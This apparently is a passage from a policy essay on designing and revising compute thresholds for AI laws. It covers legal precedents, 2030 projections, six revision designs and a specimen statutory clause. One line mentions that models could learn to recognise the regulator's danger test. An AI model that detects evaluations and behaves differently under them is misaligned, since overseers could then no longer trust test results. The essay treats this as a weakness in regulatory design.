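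Misspecified rules can cover too little or too much. In 1992 Congress wanted makers of digital recorders to pay royalties to the music industry. It expected digital tape to take over and wrote a definition that excluded recordings on computer hard drives. In 1999 a court found that an early MP3 player, which copied music from a computer, fell outside the law. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars defined them so broadly that it included ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the state had to repeal the law and write a new one.

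The article suggests stating a rule's purpose in its text, reviewing the rule regularly and giving agencies ways to update it quickly. It acknowledges that there is little evidence for the first two. Hardly any research has tested whether purpose statements work, and US agencies often treat reviews as a formality, although reviews seem to work better in some other countries. The Delaney Clause also casts doubt on purpose statements. Its purpose was obvious, but the court enforced the text because the text was clear.

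### What the cases have in common

A threshold can become stricter or more lenient without anyone changing it. The cash-reporting threshold and the Delaney Clause became stricter this way, and the broadband definition became more lenient, so government policy changed in each case without a decision to change it.

Indexing prevents this when a published measure tracks the cause of the drift. It works for merger filings and for the exemption of large consumer loans from certain disclosure rules, which regulators have just raised from $73,400 to $76,300 for 2027. But it can't correct a badly chosen starting number or a poor proxy. It would not have helped with the Delaney Clause, where the legal limit stayed at zero while measuring instruments improved, or with drones, where the concern changed.

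Scheduled reviews have a mixed record. The broadband reviews took place but mostly left the threshold unchanged. McCray and colleagues could not confirm that the six promised review cycles ever began. The pesticide and air pollution reviews, however, led to changes. Both had statutory deadlines and a defined scientific task, and opponents could sue the EPA when it was late with an air pollution review. An agency with the power to change a threshold may also leave it alone for decades, as the Treasury did with the cash-reporting threshold.

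People also adapt to a threshold, which makes its effects harder to judge. DJI built a 249-gram drone, much as Nvidia designed chips to fall just below the export limits. Criminals split cash deposits into amounts under $10,000 so often that Congress made the practice a crime in 1986. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that SVB might have managed its size and foreign business to stay under the old limits. Lawyers expect more mergers among midsize banks if the thresholds rise, because some of these banks have avoided deals that would push them over a threshold.

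Changing the measure was usually harder than changing the number, as it was for supercomputers. For pesticides, changing the measure took a court defeat, a looming deadline and an act of Congress. The switch to measuring smaller particles is an important exception, because it came from routine reviews backed by research.

The evidence in this section comes from cases that somebody thought worth writing about, and failures attract more writers. Much has been written about the Delaney Clause and SVB, but almost nothing about the consumer loan exemption, which regulators adjust every year without incident. The Institute for Law & AI says its examples are representative but hasn't compared how often rules fail in different fields. Nobody has counted how many thresholds governments revise on time, so these cases can show how revision succeeds or fails but not how often.

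## How could an AI threshold be designed for revision?

Before a legislature decides how to update a compute threshold, it has to decide which models the threshold should always cover. Under a moving-frontier rule, these are the current leading models, so the threshold rises as training runs grow. A fixed-danger rule covers models with a particular dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, and its threshold falls as developers learn to produce that ability with less compute. In 2023 a single number could serve both purposes reasonably well, because only the leading models seemed likely to have such abilities.

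### The same threshold in 2030

Suppose both rules start at 10^26 operations in 2026. Assume, purely for illustration, that leading training runs grow fourfold a year and that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. By 2030 the thresholds would be:

moving frontier: 10^26 × 4^4 ≈ 2.6 × 10^28

fixed danger: 10^26 ÷ 3^4 ≈ 1.2 × 10^24

They differ by a factor of about 20,000. The illustrative rates are close to the 4.1-fold growth and 2.8-fold fall that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* quotes from earlier research. Current estimates widen the gap. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that leading training runs have grown fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI's range for that growth is four- to sixfold, and its best guess for the yearly fall in compute needed is tenfold, with a range of 2- to 50-fold.

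| Assumption | Yearly growth | Yearly fall | Moving frontier, 2030 | Fixed danger, 2030 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 4-fold | 3-fold | 2.6 × 10^28 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 20,000 |
| Low ends | 4-fold | 2-fold | 2.6 × 10^28 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 4,000 |
| Best estimates | 5-fold | 10-fold | 6.3 × 10^28 | 10^22 | 6 million |
| High ends | 6-fold | 50-fold | 1.3 × 10^29 | 1.6 × 10^19 | 8 billion |

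Nearly all the uncertainty is about the fixed-danger threshold, which changes almost 400,000-fold between the low and high ends, compared with about fivefold for the moving-frontier threshold.

The bottom row is hard to believe, since a single chip sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second would finish a run of 1.6 × 10^19 operations in 11 hours. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models of roughly that size using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over the period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. But the experiments covered only pre-training, and large models may have gained more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found yearly falls in the compute needed ranging from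 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, and called its own method quite unreliable.

The two rates also depend on each other. The experiments with old and new designs suggest that new methods help more in larger runs. If so, the compute needed for a given ability might fall more slowly once training runs stop growing.

Growth in training compute may slow. Epoch AI expects leading training runs to reach their longest worthwhile length, about nine months, around 2027. Increases in run length have multiplied training compute by about 1.4 a year. If those increases ended after 2027, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, and the moving-frontier threshold would reach 2.3 × 10^28 in 2030 instead of 6.3 × 10^28. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips.

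On the best estimates, a fixed-danger rule would need a threshold of 10^22 FLOP by 2030. One chip could do that much computation in about 290 days, and it would cost about $10,000 at the prices Clark assumed in 2024. A legislature can't sensibly demand safety reports from everyone who could spend that. Enforcement would also fail. Barnett warns that people could train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors, and that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough. Well before 2030, a fixed-danger rule therefore has to switch from measuring compute to testing what models can do.

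A moving-frontier rule can keep using compute, but it stops covering models that were once capable enough to qualify. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* offers a justification based on US chemical law, which requires a license to manufacture a "new" substance. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of existing ones. An AI law could similarly cover models that officials don't yet understand and release them once their abilities and risks are familiar. This approach suits duties meant to reveal unknown dangers, such as testing and incident reports. But a model that can help make a pathogen doesn't become safer when a better one appears, so it makes no sense to lift safeguards against a known danger this way.

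Leaving the threshold at 10^26 operations achieves neither aim. The Center for Data Innovation cites a projection that about 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Meanwhile, developers will need far fewer operations to train models with abilities that once required 10^26.

### Six designs

| Design | Who could manipulate it | What a developer knows before training | Closest earlier case |
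|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | Developers that supply the figures | The exact threshold | Merger filings |
| Agency with delegated power | Lobbyists and political appointees | The current threshold and any proposed change | Supercomputer limits; cash reports |
| Expiry date | Anyone able to block renewal | The threshold until it expires | The 1996 pesticide law |
| Definition relative to the most advanced models | Whoever chooses the tests; companies that hide their best models | Little, because coverage depends on rivals | Supercomputer limits based on the market |
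| Compute filter, then capability tests | Developers that test weakly | Whether it must test, but not the result | Notice and license levels for computers |
| Case-by-case designation | Officials with favorites; companies with good connections | Almost nothing | Nvidia's H20 chip |

### Formulas and their data

The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold but, as Ansari points out, the Act contains no formula for adjusting it automatically. Such a formula could simply set the threshold at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that a rule of this kind would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a likely range of 6 to 35.

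A threshold tied to the largest training run would be erratic. In Kumar and Manning's data, the largest model used 46 percent of the training compute for all notable models in 2020 and 15 percent in 2022. Suppose the largest runs of the five leading developers used 20, 15, 10, 6 and 4 × 10^26 operations. A threshold of one-tenth of the largest run would be 2 × 10^26, so the law would cover all five. If the first company then trained a model with 2 × 10^28 operations, the threshold would jump to 2 × 10^27 and the law would no longer cover the other four, although their models hadn't changed. A threshold of one-tenth of the median run would stay at 10^26, because the median is 10^27 both before and after.

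Reliable figures are harder to get. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, or half of what leading models now use. A formula based on public estimates would therefore set the threshold too low. Confidential reports from developers would be better, but a leading company might understate its total, because a lower threshold would keep more of its smaller rivals subject to the law.

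*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a possible source of better figures, a log in which each company would record the chip-hours each job used, along with details such as the job's purpose and the model involved. Dean and Larsen consider the basic version too easy to cheat, but argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to deceive the auditors. An error of that size would hardly matter for a threshold that rises fivefold a year.

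The merger threshold can follow gross national product because the government publishes that figure and it is widely accepted. A fixed-danger formula would need a comparable figure for AI efficiency, and none exists. After one year, a threshold of 10^26 would fall to 5 × 10^25 at the slow end of Epoch AI's range and to 2 × 10^24 at the fast end.

Thresholds might eventually use pre-training loss. Mowshowitz suggests that companies start by publishing loss figures that are comparable only among their own models. A regulator could then require new tests whenever a company's loss fell by a set amount. But that trigger would miss gains from reinforcement learning, a drawback Kaplan also saw in limits based on loss.

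### Agencies and deadlines

Where no formula exists, a legislature can let officials use their judgment to revise a threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists the AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047 as precedents. Of these, only the AI Act's power to revise is in force.

In the United States, delegation can be slow. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that an agency normally has to publish a proposal, take comments, answer them, publish the final rule and wait another 30 to 60 days. This takes several months to several years, and White House review of important rules typically adds several months. If a change took 18 months while training runs grew fivefold a year, the runs would be 11 times as large by then. Congress can shorten the steps or set a deadline. An agency can also skip some steps for "good cause". The Commerce Department, for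 example, waived the usual 30-day wait for its October 2023 restrictions on AI chips.

The wording of an agency's power to revise a threshold matters too. US courts used to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. In 2010 the Energy Department decided that "small electric motors" included motors of up to three horsepower, and a court deferred to it when manufacturers sued. The same definition would be harder to defend now.

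An AI law should state that the agency may redefine a frontier model. If the law mentions only the compute threshold, as SB 1047 did, the agency may be unable to replace compute with a better measure. But a very broad power is also risky, because courts may object if Congress leaves major policy decisions to officials.

An expiry date puts pressure on whoever dislikes the rule that would apply afterward. If the whole duty lapses when the threshold expires, opponents of the law need only prevent a vote. If a stricter threshold takes effect instead, companies that want relief have to ask for a review. The 1996 pesticide law is the closest precedent, because the threat of the old zero limit drove farmers and manufacturers to seek a new statute, although no threshold formally expired. A threshold of 10^26 that reverted to 10^25 might motivate AI companies similarly. However, a developer planning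 a model between those numbers wouldn't know its duties until the vote.

### Definitions based on capability

A relative definition can set either a moving standard or a fixed one. The AI Act compares a model with the most advanced models, so its standard rises with the frontier. The May 2024 version of SB 1047 compared a model with what 10^26 operations could achieve in 2024, so its standard stayed fixed. Legislators removed that comparison after critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation.

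Relative definitions are hard to plan around. A developer starting a nine-month training run can't know how good its rivals' models will be when the run ends. The most advanced model may also be unreleased, in which case a public comparison would understate the frontier. Labels such as "at the frontier" also go out of date. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described 10^25 FLOP as at the frontier and 10^26 as above it. Less than two years later, leading models use about 10^27.

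In August 2026, the Center for Data Innovation proposed that Congress give the job of defining frontier models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that evaluates AI models. CAISI would consult companies, write a "dynamic definition" based on capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk, and set up a process for updating it regularly.

But under the proposal, the definition should both track dangerous capabilities and cover only a relatively small number of models, and these aims may conflict. If hundreds of models could help a novice make a pathogen, CAISI would have to abandon one aim. Consultation also carries a risk seen with the supercomputer limits, which officials based on computer makers' forecasts of their own sales.

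Anthropic would base the threshold on compute now and perhaps add a capability threshold later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train. Its framework doesn't specify what should prompt the change. On Epoch AI's best guess, a model that took 10^25 operations to train when the framework appeared in June 2026 would take 10^24 a year later, so a capability threshold could be needed soon. Waiting won't necessarily make testing easier. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

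A regulator could use both compute and test results, with a compute threshold determining which models are tested. This would resemble the separate notice and license levels for supercomputers. An AI developer might notify the regulator of any run above 10^25 operations, test the model, and apply safeguards only if the results called for them. The main drawback is the demand on the regulator's time, since Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 165 models above that level by the end of 2028.

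The filter also misses models that become dangerous through heavy computation during use. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) describes an ability that would normally require 10^26 training operations but might require only 10^24 if the model could make many attempts at each problem. Ansari concludes that compute thresholds are still useful for initial screening but need support from rules about how companies run their models. Commercial technology already exists for 15 of 20 ways to monitor or control models in use, though none is adequate against a capable government running the model itself.

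Designating models one at a time handles such exceptions best, but it is also the easiest design to abuse, because an official can name one company's model and leave a rival's alone. Nvidia could not have used any published number to predict that its H20 chip would need a license, or that the government would later change its mind. Anthropic's framework suggests safeguards that would suit designation, such as requiring the agency to treat equally capable models alike and giving developers access to a fast court hearing.

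### The case against easy revision

A procedure that makes a threshold easy to tighten usually makes it easy to loosen. Companies can afford to send lawyers to every review, while campaigners may have relied on a brief period of public attention to win the original law. Industry groups lobbied before officials raised the supercomputer limits and before legislators weakened SB 53.

Pressure to loosen a threshold is also likely to be greatest when the threshold matters most. A rule has few opponents until models approach it. Then developers face delays and expense, and the absence of past disasters makes the rule look unnecessary. Congress raised the main bank threshold after years of economic growth, and Silicon Valley Bank failed five years later. As its models neared some of its thresholds, Anthropic dropped its promise to keep its own risks acceptable regardless of what rivals did. Both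 cases show when demand for relief arises, though neither proves that the old rule would have prevented harm.

Frequent changes also make duties harder to plan for. Suppose a developer starts a six-month run of 8 × 10^25 operations under a threshold of 10^26, and the agency lowers the threshold to 5 × 10^25 in the fourth month. If the law requires protection against theft throughout training, the developer can't provide it for the months already past. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that companies unsure of a law's scope may do more than it requires or break it by accident, and the public bears some of the consequences. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns of a growing patchwork if five or ten more states write their own definitions. The patchwork would also keep changing if each state revised its definition every year.

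These are good arguments against letting officials change a threshold at will, but they don't justify keeping it fixed. Even if the threshold stayed at 10^26, the number of models above it could grow about sevenfold between 2027 and 2030. Developers need to know the threshold before they start training, but it can still change over time. Lawyers manage well with a merger threshold that changes every January because they know the formula.

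Lobbyists also have less opportunity to influence a formula than an annual decision. For decisions that require judgment, a law can allow fast, temporary tightening in emergencies but require any discretionary loosening to be slow and public. The July 2025 version of SB 53 came closer to the opposite, since it let the attorney general raise the threshold but not extend the law to developers far behind the frontier.

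### A specimen clause

The clause below is for a hypothetical national law that takes effect in January 2027. It uses a compute formula to follow the frontier and a capability test for known dangers, because by 2030 no single compute threshold could do both.

1. **Target.** This law is meant to reveal dangers in the most capable general-purpose AI models before release. It is also meant to keep safeguards on any model that gives a novice serious help in causing mass deaths.
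2. **Proxy.** A developer must notify the agency before training a model with more compute than the threshold, and must have an independent tester examine the model before release. The threshold starts at 10^26 operations. From July 1, 2028, it is one-tenth of the median of the largest training runs completed in the previous calendar year by the five developers with the largest runs, counting one run for each developer.
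3. **Counting.** Training compute includes all computation used to improve the model before release, including reinforcement learning, making synthetic data and training any teacher model.
4. **Data source.** By January 31 each year, every developer that completed a run above the threshold in the previous year reports its largest total from audited computing logs. The agency publishes the new threshold by March 1 and keeps the companies' totals confidential.
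5. **Known dangers.** The agency may test any model. A developer whose model fails the agency's published danger test must apply the safeguards listed in this law, however little compute the model used.
6. **Changes during training.** A new threshold takes effect on July 1 and applies only to runs that start on or after that date.
7. **Review date.** By July 1, 2029, and every two years after that, an independent panel reports on whether compute still identifies the most capable models. After public comment, the agency may replace compute with another measure if it publishes its evidence.
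8. **Emergency power.** If the agency has evidence of serious and immediate danger from models below the threshold, it may lower the threshold or name individual models at once, including models in training. The order lasts 180 days, and developers may challenge it in court. The agency may not use this power to raise the threshold.
9. **Default.** If the agency doesn't publish a new threshold, the old one stays in force. If the panel's report is late, the threshold may not rise until the report appears.

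The counting rule builds on the AI Act. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) quotes the Act's explanatory text, which counts activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment" and gives pre-training, synthetic data and fine-tuning as examples. The clause adds teacher models to close the gap left by distillation. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose useful standards for such a definition: it should still work when companies relabel what they do, experts should largely agree on how to apply it, and it should err toward counting too much.

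The danger test is the weakest part of the clause. A small developer may never tell the agency about its model, so the agency would need the staff to find and test models it suspects are dangerous. It would also need to replace the test as models mastered it or learned to recognize it.

Suppose the median of the five runs in 2027 is 5 × 10^27 operations, and the agency publishes a threshold of 5 × 10^26 by March 1, 2028. A developer that starts a run of 3 × 10^26 operations that May must still notify the agency, because the old threshold of 10^26 applies until July, but a developer that starts the same run in August need not. If the agency misses its deadline, the old threshold stays in place and both developers must notify, which gives companies a reason to press the agency to publish the new one.

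In September, the agency tests a distilled model whose total, including its teacher, is 2 × 10^25 operations. The model fails, so its developer must apply the safeguards immediately. If the agency has evidence of immediate danger from other models with similar totals, it can lower the threshold to 10^25 for 180 days while it tests them.
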